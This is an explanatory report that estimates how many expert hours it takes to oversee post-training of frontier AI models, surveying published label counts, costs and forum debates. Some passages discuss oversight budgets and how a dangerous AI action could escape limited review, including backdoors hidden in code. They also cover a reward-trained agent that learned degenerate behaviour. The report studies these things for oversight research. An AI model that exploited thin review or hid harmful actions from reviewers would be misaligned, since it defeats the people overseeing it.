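# Estimating the total expert hours needed to oversee frontier AI training

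## The quantity being estimated and the basic calculation

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. In post-training, examples, preferences and rewards shape how the model behaves. People supply much of this guidance by writing sample answers, comparing outputs and setting the standards that software uses to grade the rest. Almost any careful adult can do this for everyday questions, but judging a model that drafts contracts or plans experiments as well as a professional takes another professional, whose time is scarce.

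The quantity to estimate is the number of expert-hours needed to oversee the post-training of a model that matches or exceeds experts. An expert-hour is an hour of work by someone qualified to judge the task. Published estimates are few and mostly informal. The first step in making one is to identify what people do in post-training.

### How post-training uses human judgment

The simplest contribution is a demonstration. A person writes the answer that the model should have given to a prompt (a user's request), and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. The method that became standard comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, with the help of 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. Their demonstration set contained about 13,000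 prompts.

Giving preferences takes less work, since the person only looks at two or more outputs for the same prompt and marks which is best. InstructGPT's contractors did this for about 33,000 prompts. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that preferences are used because many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to state as an exact rule.

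People can't rank every output a model produces in training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the human rankings and then scores far more outputs than people could. It gives each output a score s, and the chance that a person prefers output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. For InstructGPT, this last step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

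With a verifiable reward, a program scores each output, so no person has to judge it. The program can run unit tests on code, for example, or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known answer. Verma's practitioner's handbook, *What Broke & Why* (2026), distinguishes preference tuning, which uses a learned judge, from verifiable rewards, which use a program. According to Lambert, developers are using more computation at every stage of post-training and shifting towards verifiable rewards.

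Unit tests can't grade a legal memo, though, so for such work developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that experts write and an AI judge applies to each output. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam. Because experts write the criteria but the AI does the grading, it is harder to decide whose hours to count.

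### A Fermi estimate with four factors

A Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, splits an unknown quantity into factors that someone can guess one at a time, then multiplies the guesses. It aims only at the right order of magnitude, or factor of ten: enough to tell 100,000 hours from a million. For expert oversight the calculation is

H = N × t × r × o

H is the total expert hours for one training run, meaning one complete post-training of one model, including every round in which people supply new judgments. N is the number of expert labels in the run, where a label is a qualified person's judgment on one piece of model work, such as a score, a preference or a verdict. Review time, t, is the hours one expert spends on one label. Redundancy, r, is the number of experts who independently judge the same item. N counts each item only once, because multiplying by r accounts for the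 repeat judgments.

The overhead factor, o, is total paid hours divided by hours spent judging. It covers training reviewers, writing their guidelines, checking quality and settling disagreements. Some of those paid hours may be worked by project managers rather than experts, so H slightly overstates expert time.

Suppose a run needs 30,000 labels, close to the size of InstructGPT's comparison set. Each takes two hours, because the work under review is a long report or a body of code instead of a chatbot's reply. Two experts judge every item, and overhead adds half as much again:

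30,000 × 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 180,000 hours

Judging takes 120,000 hours and the surrounding work takes 60,000, for a total of 180,000. A full-time year is about 1,800 hours (45 weeks of 40 hours), so the total comes to 100 person-years. The inputs are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and any of them could be far off for a real run.

Because the factors multiply, changing one changes the total in the same proportion. N depends heavily on sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each label. A training method that got the same result from a tenth of the labels would cut the total in the example to 18,000 hours.

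The calculation can also start from the expert hours available. Dividing them by the number of model actions to judge gives the oversight budget per action. For example, 180,000 hours spread over ten million actions leaves about 65 seconds for each.

### What goes into the count

Counting everything that receives a score can inflate N by a factor of thousands. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded roughly 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, checked it against the experts' grades, and gave it to an AI judge. Training then generated eight outputs for each of 79,000 prompts, or 632,000 outputs in one pass. Only the hundred or so expert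 grades belong in N. The trained model found the right documents somewhat more often than versions trained on pass-or-fail rewards, by up to 6% on one measure. But the task was narrow and the model was small, so the ratio of about 6,000 scored outputs per expert grade should not be used to estimate the ratio in frontier training.

The unit of a human label can also vary. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise preferences. Lambert's table lists about 100,000 preferences for InstructGPT, while Ouyang and colleagues count 33,000 prompts, and the two figures may well describe the same work. Either unit is fine as long as t is measured per the same unit.

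N excludes labels from AI systems, though Lambert notes that much of what is called human feedback is now AI feedback. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI preference data at equal cost. The AI data achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it on helpfulness only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and on summarization did not match it at any budget tested. But most people can judge a summary, so these results are weak evidence about work that experts find hard.

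The total also includes the hours that go into rubrics. If these are left out, a model that trains on rubrics seems to need almost no expert time, because the experts did their judging earlier. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the data company Scale AI, reports more than 2,800 hours of human labour for 101 research prompts and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per prompt and a little over an hour per criterion. One person drafted each item, another reviewed it and sent it back for changes, and a third made the final adjustments.

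The figure can be far lower. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of 9,430 criteria that took more than 400 hours of expert review, or about two and a half minutes each. Software first extracted the criteria from investigative articles written by experts, and people then revised and reviewed them. The total excludes the time the experts spent on the articles, where they had already done much of the slow thinking.

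Both of those sets are used to test models, but the same kind of material also works for training. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, built a training set of 1,000 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. After training on it, a small model satisfied 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on prompts it had not seen. (The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells such data.) At 28 hours per prompt, which is probably too many for prompts that are mostly business writing and scheduling, a set of that size would take 28,000 hours. Those hours already include the reviewers' time, so they can be added to the 180,000 without further multiplying, which raises the total by about 15%.

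Pre-release checks take expert time beyond that spent on training labels. InstructGPT's contractors supplied training labels and also rated outputs on a test set, but the test ratings were used only to evaluate the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists targeted red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, for cybersecurity and biology, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert humans and external testers plus more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for ways around the model's safeguards. GPU-hours are machine time, so they don't count toward H. If "oversight" means everything between a trained model and its release to the public, the estimate should include the human part of this testing, which the 180,000-hour example omits because it covers only training labels.

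A year of runs takes more expert hours than one run, though how many more is unclear. N already includes the rounds within a run. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, Meta's Llama 2 went through five rounds of preference training, Llama 3.1 through six and Nvidia's Nemotron through four. Developers also release new versions quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, distinguishes July and August versions of the same model, both in use at once. Four runs a year, with fresh labels for each, would raise the total from 180,000 hours to 720,000.

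It is harder to determine whether each model needs new labels. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried and failed to train one model on preferences about another's outputs, though they had only a small data contract. Rubrics should carry over better because they describe the task rather than a particular model's answers. But they also become less useful as models improve. Mehta and colleagues point out that a task every model passes gives no training signal, so a stronger model needs harder prompts. A yearly total should also include hours spent on abandoned experiments, which a count for one finished model omits.

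The last choice is whose hours count as expert hours. InstructGPT's contractors had to pass a screening test, a much weaker requirement than a professional licence. Sharma and colleagues define an "expert" as someone with a strong science or engineering background and skill in designing tasks, not as a specialist in each prompt's subject. At the stricter end, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters advertising that rate for attorneys.

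The same worker can do both expert and non-expert work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI, describes Katya, a former journalist and content marketer who found work through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. In Katya's first project, people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took several hours. In the second, Katya graded chatbot conversations for tone and for following instructions, and many of the users seemed to be practising English. The first project could plausibly count as expert work in copywriting, but any attentive rater could do the second.

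Headcounts alone do not give the total hours either. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, but some worked 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. At 10 hours a week, the 100 person-years in the example would take 400 people.

### When the model is better than the reviewer

In this report, a model is superhuman at a task when its work is better than the qualified person reviewing it could produce. The term applies task by task, so a model may be superhuman at answering contract questions but mediocre at negotiating.

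Preference training relies on work being easier to judge than to do, and this seems to hold even for work somewhat above the expert's own level. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 contract law questions and then graded answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from an AI. The AI's answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, so experts can pick out work they prefer to their peers'. These preferences don't establish that the winning answers were more correct, since a fluent mistake can also win. The questions were also in the professors' own field, and a reviewer would have much less basis for judging a long proof or a research plan whose results take months to appear.

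The difficulty first increases t, because reviewers have to reconstruct reasoning they would not have found themselves, and perhaps r, because they disagree more. Past some point, extra time stops helping. If most experts in a field share a blind spot, a second and third reviewer will repeat the first one's error. H includes those hours too, so it estimates the time needed to collect the labels without guaranteeing that they are right.

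Verifiable rewards avoid part of this problem. A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not any mathematician could have written it, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

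## Estimates that have been put forward

The closest thing to a public debate about total hours is a short exchange in the comments under a forum post, Jacob Hilton's *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022). Alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Hilton, an alignment researcher, gave no figure in the post but argued that the amount of data matters because it determines how a team would have to collect it. A team can scrutinise every item in a small dataset and perhaps consult the public about each one. If the dataset has to be large, the team must delegate, which means deciding whom to trust, writing training materials, checking the results and guarding against people who insert errors on purpose.

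Nearly all of that extra work falls under the overhead factor, so a higher N probably means a higher o, and the total would grow faster than the number of labels. Hilton expected that developers might collect both a large amount of cheaper data and a small amount of very careful data. The post gives reasons the requirement could fall as models improve and reasons it could stay high, but does not conclude which is more likely.

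### A few hundred hours or a few hundred thousand

A commenter first wrote that it was reasonable to aim for an amount of data within two orders of magnitude of what training on human feedback then used. In reply to a question from Hilton, the commenter clarified that this meant up to a hundred times as much, and added that under a few hundred hours of feedback would be a good goal. That would keep the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make a system aligned, small enough for developers to accept easily. The commenter expected training to rely heavily on unlabelled data, but could offer only intuition for why this was possible.

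Hilton replied that the commenter's two targets were inconsistent. Recent projects had used thousands of hours of human feedback, so a hundred times more would be far above a few hundred hours. If those projects used 3,000 hours, the commenter's upper limit is 300,000 hours, about a thousand times the goal of perhaps 300.

Hilton shared the hunch that alignment would not need much data in the end, but thought that developers would probably accept spending more than 1% of total training costs on it, "essentially because people don't want to die". They could then afford well over a hundred times more alignment data if necessary.

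The numbers reflected a disagreement about method. The commenter thought that clever training methods would replace most of the data, and that nobody should plan on collecting near-perfect labels in bulk. Hilton answered that several leading proposals for overseeing strong models still depend on good data. One of them is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. If the judgments are poor, the method fails however clever it is. Hilton's argument seems right, but it only shows that the data must be good, and a few hundred hours of excellent work would meet that requirement.

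Another comment made a comparison with web search, where Google employs thousands of professional raters to judge results and trains them on a 200-page handbook. A thousand raters working full time would put in 1.8 million hours a year. The comment doesn't include their actual hours, and rating search results takes no professional qualification. Still, the comparison suggests that a large company will pay for human judgment on that scale to keep one product working.

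### What 1% of a training run buys

Hilton's reply starts from "thousands of hours", which can be checked against a figure from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, nearly seven times the 3,000 assumed above. The contractors' demonstrations and rankings covered about 46,000 prompts. If the 20,000 hours went into those two sets, each prompt took an average of about 26 minutes. That figure combines review time, redundancy and overhead, which OpenAI doesn't separate.

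With 3,000 hours as the base, the 1% argument works out like this:

3,000 hours × 100 = 300,000 hours

300,000 hours × $100 an hour = $30 million

A hundredfold increase over InstructGPT's 20,000 hours is two million hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $200 million, or 1% of a $20 billion training run. For a $3 billion run, 1% is $30 million, which would cover only 300,000 hours, or 15 times what InstructGPT used.

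Training runs were also much cheaper when Hilton wrote. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. One percent of that is $400,000, or 4,000 hours at $100 an hour. That is roughly what Hilton said projects were already using, so it would have left almost nothing for an increase. The same study found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would rise from $40 million to $3 billion in about five years, so a model of GPT-4's rank would cost that much to train around 2028. These figures leave out salaries and abandoned experiments. If "total training costs" includes them, 1% would pay for more hours.

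The hourly rate matters just as much. Hilton was discussing human feedback in general, and most of it did not come from specialists. At $20 an hour, 1% of a $3 billion run buys 1.5 million hours, which is 500 times the 3,000-hour base. At the $400 an hour that recruiters have advertised for attorneys, it buys 75,000 hours, or 25 times the base. Hilton's claim therefore holds comfortably for ordinary raters on a run of that size, but at the attorneys' rate a hundredfold increase would cost 4% of the run.

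*Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* quotes a rough guess by Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. That includes researchers, software and computing as well as contractors, so the share for human feedback was smaller. Leike also thought most of the cost didn't depend on the size of the model. The same effort on a model ten times as expensive to develop would then come to 0.5–2% of that model's development cost, though Leike expected developers to put more effort into aligning expensive models.

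InstructGPT is a weak guide to what a company would pay for safety alone, because the feedback also made a better product to sell. According to OpenAI, people preferred its outputs to those of a model 100 times larger. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested a similar range in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra wrote that work on aligning models at tasks where they outdo many people could absorb a constant share of all machine-learning activity, such as 1% or 5%. Most of that work would be engineering, so the share can't be converted into hours of judgment. If human data already costs more than computing, as *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates, 1% is far below current spending.

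Even if every input were settled, the 1% argument would give only the number of hours a developer could buy. Hilton didn't offer it as an estimate of how many hours a superhuman model would need.

### The budget for each action

Scalable oversight means techniques for telling whether an AI's action is good that keep working when the AI is very capable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers the case where people could understand any one action if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes too many for anyone to study each one that long. He thinks this case is more central than the one people often picture, in which an action is so subtle that no human could understand it.

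A developer that has to oversee many actions can spend only a tiny part of the project's budget on reviewing each one, and reviewers will miss any problem that takes longer to find than that allows. Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early models that aren't much smarter than people. A dangerous action by such a model would probably be caught if the whole project's budget went into reviewing it, but it could easily be missed in the review a developer would actually pay for.

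Shlegeris gives no numbers, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a developer has one million expert hours:

1,000,000 hours ÷ 10,000,000 actions = 6 minutes each

1,000,000 hours ÷ 10,000 actions = 100 hours each

These are paid hours, so they also have to cover repeat reviews and overhead. If two reviewers check each action and the overhead factor is 1.5, each reviewer has two minutes per action in the first case and about 33 hours in the second.

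An example in the comments illustrates what that time has to cover. Someone tells an AI to add a feature to a codebase, and it writes the code, runs some tests and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. That means understanding parts of the existing code, the tests the AI added and the change's purpose, and perhaps reading through everything the AI did. A reviewer could skim a short change in two minutes, and a good engineer could audit most changes properly in 33 hours.

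One reader objected that it isn't clear what it means to understand a single action. If an AI solving a maze turns left, the turn makes sense only as part of the whole route. The reply was that reviewers don't need to know the best solution, only enough to tell how good the AI's solution is. In the maze, they can check where the AI ended up and how long it took. This answers the objection, but a budget per action still means little until someone defines an action, which could be one command or a month-long project.

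Shlegeris regards sample efficiency as a key unknown, since a model that learns more from each label might do best with far fewer and much more expensive ones. Slow reviews also cause delays that H doesn't measure. While a reviewer spends 33 hours on one action, AI agents may have to wait for the verdict, and training on a model's latest outputs works less well when the labels arrive late. Shlegeris calls this delay latency and distinguishes it from throughput, the number of labels a budget can produce. Hiring more experts raises throughput but helps much less with latency, because ten engineers usually can't audit one change in a tenth of the time.

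This argument improves on the 1% argument by connecting money to what reviewers can detect. To turn it into an estimate, someone would have to measure how review quality rises with time spent. Shlegeris called for that research, especially on checking code for hidden backdoors.

### Ten thousand years of task time

Much larger figures come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate that using as much computing on this stage as frontier developers used on pre-training would take about 10,000 years of "model-facing task-time", the time people would need to do the same tasks. The three work at Mechanize, which builds training tasks of this kind.

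Barnett and colleagues start from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to do them all, or about six years without a break. R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run on the scale of frontier pre-training would use about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If the model made the same number of attempts at each task and the same number of passes through the set, the run would need enough tasks to occupy a person for a thousand times as long, or about 6,000 years. Barnett and colleagues raise this to roughly 10,000 years and treat only the order of magnitude as likely to be right. If the model made twice as many attempts at each task, the same amount of computing would require tasks that take a person half as long in total.

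Ten thousand years of continuous work is 88 million hours, or almost 49,000 working years. Barnett and colleagues compare the total to software projects such as the game GTA V, which they estimate took around 10,000 years of human effort each. If those are ordinary working years, the training tasks would take about as much effort as five such projects.

None of this is expert review time, because the rewards are verifiable. H should include the hours of the people who build the tasks and make sure the scoring works, but there is no figure for those hours. Barnett and colleagues hope to limit them through replication training, in which a model has to copy an existing piece of software and the original program serves as the answer key. But they acknowledge that writing thorough tests takes substantial engineering effort.

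The ratio of preparation time to task time is unknown. Experts would need 880,000 hours if they spent one hour for every 100 hours of task time, or 8,800 if they spent one for every 10,000. The ratio could plausibly be near the low end for copying software, since one reference program can support many tasks. It is likely to be much higher for work that needs expert-written rubrics, because the research prompts that Sharma and colleagues assembled took about 28 hours of labour each.

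*roi* (2026), a personal blog post with an answer that reads like a chatbot's, gets another large figure by dividing the cost of a training run by an assumed expert rate of $200 an hour. This gives 500,000 expert hours for a $100 million run and 5 million for a $1 billion run. These would be hours of oversight only if the developer spent its entire budget on experts and nothing on computers. At Hilton's 1%, the two budgets would pay for 5,000 and 50,000 hours.

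### Whether the hours recur

In an early Arbital post, *Efficient feedback*, Paul Christiano, who later led a human-feedback project at OpenAI, explained why each new model might need fresh labels. A database of questions with human-written answers can train any number of models. Scores for a model's own answers are harder to reuse, because another model will give different answers. Even a single model's answers change as it learns, so people have to keep supplying new scores throughout training. Christiano gave no figures, but thought the expense already held back research and might remain an obstacle in the long term.

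Christiano's main remedy was what developers now call a reward model. He also recommended asking people only about the most informative cases, combining their feedback with other data that is easier to get, and collecting comparisons instead of absolute scores. With absolute scores, raters would have to keep adjusting what counts as a seven out of ten as a model improves, whereas a reward model that has learned which of two answers is better can stay in use.

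OpenAI's experience suggests that some of the work carries over from one model to the next. *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* quotes Leike recalling that it took about nine months to get from GPT-3 to an aligned version. Later the team could produce a fairly good model within three months, partly because it could reuse much of its data and code. Leike didn't expect this to last, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, the old techniques are no longer enough and developers need AI assistance to judge the outputs.

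Leike (2023), in *사회적가치도입을위한제안*, the Korean version of a proposal for bringing society's values into AI, considers questions on which informed people disagree because they care about different things. One way to settle such a question is a citizens' panel, a randomly chosen group that studies the issue and debates it. Leike estimates that a reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and thinks AI systems will face millions of such questions. Holding a panel for each one would be too expensive, since a million panels at $200,000 each would cost $200 billion.

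Leike proposed recording people as they deliberate on a sample of questions and training a language model to imitate them. The model could then simulate panels for the remaining questions, while real people kept checking some of the results. Panel members aren't experts in the sense used here, but whenever a judgment needs many reviewers, people can settle very few questions directly. Leike doesn't say how many recorded deliberations would be enough, so the proposal gives no total either.

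*Reverse Supervision at Scale* (2025) argues that the human hours can't shrink to zero, however fast computers become. With two possible labels per item, a set of 100 items has 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings, and no amount of computing reveals which one people intended. In the paper's account, computing can spread a small, trusted set of labels across a much larger body of data, but people still have to supply that set, settle the hard cases and notice when the system drifts. A total of a few hundred hours would be compatible with this argument.

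### The figures side by side

No public calculation appears to multiply all four factors for a model that matches or exceeds experts. Developers that buy expert data have to budget for it, so private versions probably exist. Recent published work on costs covers much less. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, put the cost of a human preference at $1.30, counting only the annotators' labour. The figure is deliberately low and based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. At $100 an hour, $1.30 pays for about 47 seconds of an expert's time.

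The figures below range from a few hundred hours to 88 million. They differ mostly because they measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Only the commenter's goal and Hilton's reply concern the same quantity, and they differ by a factor of about a thousand. The arithmetic in the table's worked examples was done for this section and does not come from the named sources.

| Source | What it measures | Amount | Main assumptions | What is missing |
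|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Hilton's post (2022) | A goal for human feedback | Under a few hundred hours | Unlabelled data does much of the work | All four factors; any evidence beyond intuition |
| Hilton (2022) | Feedback a developer could afford | Over 100 times the "thousands of hours" then in use; worked example: 300,000 hours | Developers accept a cost upwards of 1% of training | All four factors; hourly rate; how much feedback a model needs |
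| OpenAI (2022) | Feedback used for InstructGPT | About 20,000 hours | Screened contractors; tasks that are mostly easy to judge | Split between review time, redundancy and overhead; expert-level work |
| Leike's guess | InstructGPT's total development cost | 5–20% of GPT-3's | Most of the cost doesn't depend on model size | Hours; the share that went to human feedback |
| Shlegeris (2024) | Human labour per action | No figure; worked example: 6 minutes or 100 hours | Many actions need oversight; people could understand each one given time | Total hours; number of actions; how quality rises with time |
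| Barnett and colleagues (2025) | Time people would need to do the training tasks | About 10,000 years, or 88 million hours | Attempts and passes as for DeepSeek-R1; programs do the scoring | Expert time to build and check the tasks |
| *roi* (2026) | Whole training cost converted into expert time | 500,000 to 5 million hours | $200 an hour; runs of $100 million to $1 billion | The share of the budget that goes to oversight; all four factors |

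## How many expert labels a training run needs

The number of labels, N, has the longest public record of the four factors in the calculation, with counts going back to 2017. But ordinary contractors and crowdworkers supplied most of those labels, and the newest reports mostly count labels from other AI models.

### Counts from 2017 to 2026

Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 judgments, made in less than an hour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and marked which they preferred. A reward model scored everything else the robot did. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reported double backflips from 300 judgments, using a reward model whose scores could depend on a whole sequence of movements, including the number of turns so far.

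Language models took far more labels. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected about 162,000 comparisons at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies or, if their job was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues asked people to mark each step of solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or nearly 11 per solution. Counting one label per solution instead of one per step would make the total about a tenth as large.

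Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1.4 million human comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives only shares, not a total: 82% of the comparisons were general English, 7% coding, and 6% reasoning and tool use. The coding, reasoning and tool-use comparisons are the most likely to have required special skills, and there would have been about 180,000 of them if the total had matched Llama 2's.

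In work published since 2025, machines do much of the judging. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes 66,000 preference pairs, all judged by another DeepSeek model. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), GPT-4o or a rule-based program supplied at least 260,000 of about 420,000 preference labels. For *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), an AI judge scored several answers to each prompt, and the developers paired the best answer with the worst. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) used 3,995 tasks with automatic checkers for its reasoning stage, which raised one model's score on a maths competition from 70 to 85. People often audit the machines' labels. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), researchers checked 450 machine-made labels and corrected 46.

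| Year | Source | Labels | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | 900 comparisons, for one backflip | The researchers |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | 13,000 demonstrations; rankings for 33,000 prompts | Screened contractors |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | 162,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers |
| 2023 | Lightman and colleagues | 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions | Human labellers |
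| 2023 | *Llama 2* | 27,540 demonstrations; 1,418,091 comparisons | Human annotators |
| 2024 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | No total; six rounds of new preferences | Human annotators |
| 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1* | Thousands of starting examples; 66,000 preference pairs; 106,000 safety labels | DeepSeek-V3, for the preference pairs |
| 2025 | *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 3,995 tasks with checkers, for the reasoning stage | Programs |
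| 2025 | *Reward Reasoning Model* | About 420,000 preference pairs | GPT-4o or a program, for at least 260,000 |
| 2026 | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Preference pairs, no total | An AI judge |
| 2026 | *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* | 450 machine-made labels audited | The researchers |

Large totals for human labels disappear from the table after 2023 partly because companies changed what they disclose. Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in a single year, which suggests that developers still buy a lot of human work without publishing the totals. The table records published projects, so it is a poor guide to what frontier developers buy now.

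### Episodes and the share that experts judge

An episode is one attempt by the model at one task. If a run has E episodes and experts supply labels for a share s of them, then

N = E × s

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, shows how large E, the number of episodes, can be. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million episodes. N would have been 53,000 if experts had judged 1% of them, and 5,300 if they had judged 0.1%. Most disagreement about N comes from disagreement about s, the share of episodes that experts judge, which can be anywhere from almost zero to one.

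Reward models brought the first big reduction. Christiano and colleagues gave feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions and estimated that learning a reward model reduced the human input needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. How far s can fall depends on how long the labels stay useful. When the same researchers collected all the labels at the start of training, results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. *Llama 2* describes a similar problem with language. A reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chatbot changes, so Meta gathered new preferences on the latest version before each round of training.

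Christiano and colleagues handled this by collecting labels less often as training went on, roughly halving the rate each time the amount of training doubled. If the rate is c/T after T steps, the labels collected between steps T₀ and T₁ add up to c × ln(T₁/T₀). Making a run ten times longer adds about 2.3c labels, whatever its original length, and s falls steadily. This schedule worked for simple games and simulated robots, but a language model given new kinds of task throughout training may need labels at a steadier rate.

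AI graders can take over whole categories of judgment. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. Harmlessness accounts for 44,000 of the 162,000 comparisons in Bai and colleagues' data, so the same substitution would remove 27% of the human labels. Someone still has to check whether the grader agrees with people. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared verdicts on 150 pairs of answers from two versions of a model. The majority of four AI judges favoured one version in 95 pairs, while the majority of three people favoured it in only 76. The people weren't experts, so this doesn't show which verdicts were better, but a developer who relied on the AI judges alone would have seen a much clearer win.

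Rubrics reduce s because one list of criteria can score many attempts, and a model can learn to write rubrics for new tasks. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of research reports, and a model learned from their preferences to write criteria for each query. The annotators' judgments then influence scores on queries that none of them has seen.

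With verifiable rewards, extra attempts at a task take no human time, but someone has to provide the answer key or the tests. R1-Zero's training covered 32 questions per step and went through the question set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions. (Barnett and colleagues assumed 600,000 for R1, about three times as many, but they were estimating only the order of magnitude.) The model made 16 attempts at each question per pass, or about 26 in total. If experts had written every answer from scratch, they would have supplied one label for every 26 episodes, or about 4%, a larger share than Christiano and colleagues needed with a reward model. Verifiable rewards save the most expert time when the answers already exist, as with old exam questions, or when checking an answer doesn't require knowing it beforehand.

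### When a program checks the proof

Mathematical proof is the best example of checking without an answer key. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the result on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the models found the proof on October 18 and that OpenAI had a version the next day in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. No mathematician had to read the argument line by line to establish that it was valid. The same kind of checker can score millions of attempts during training, although this proof was not itself a training episode.

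The expert still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, which is one judgment about a statement usually far shorter than its proof. OpenAI also asked outside experts to organise groups to study the new results, and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The hours these groups spend go into understanding the mathematics, so they count toward N only if they feed back into training. A physics result in the same announcement needed more conventional review. 杨 reports that the mathematics and computer science proofs had Lean versions, while experts including a Nobel laureate were examining the physics.

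A larger release earlier that month shows how much checking can be left to people even in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems for which OpenAI had published results on October 6. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of them, leaving more than 200 without one. As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". If experts had to review everything without a certificate, s for that release would be more than half.

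### Why the count could fall

In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, Hilton lists several reasons to expect models to need fewer labels over time. One is that larger models learn more from each example, particularly after pre-training.

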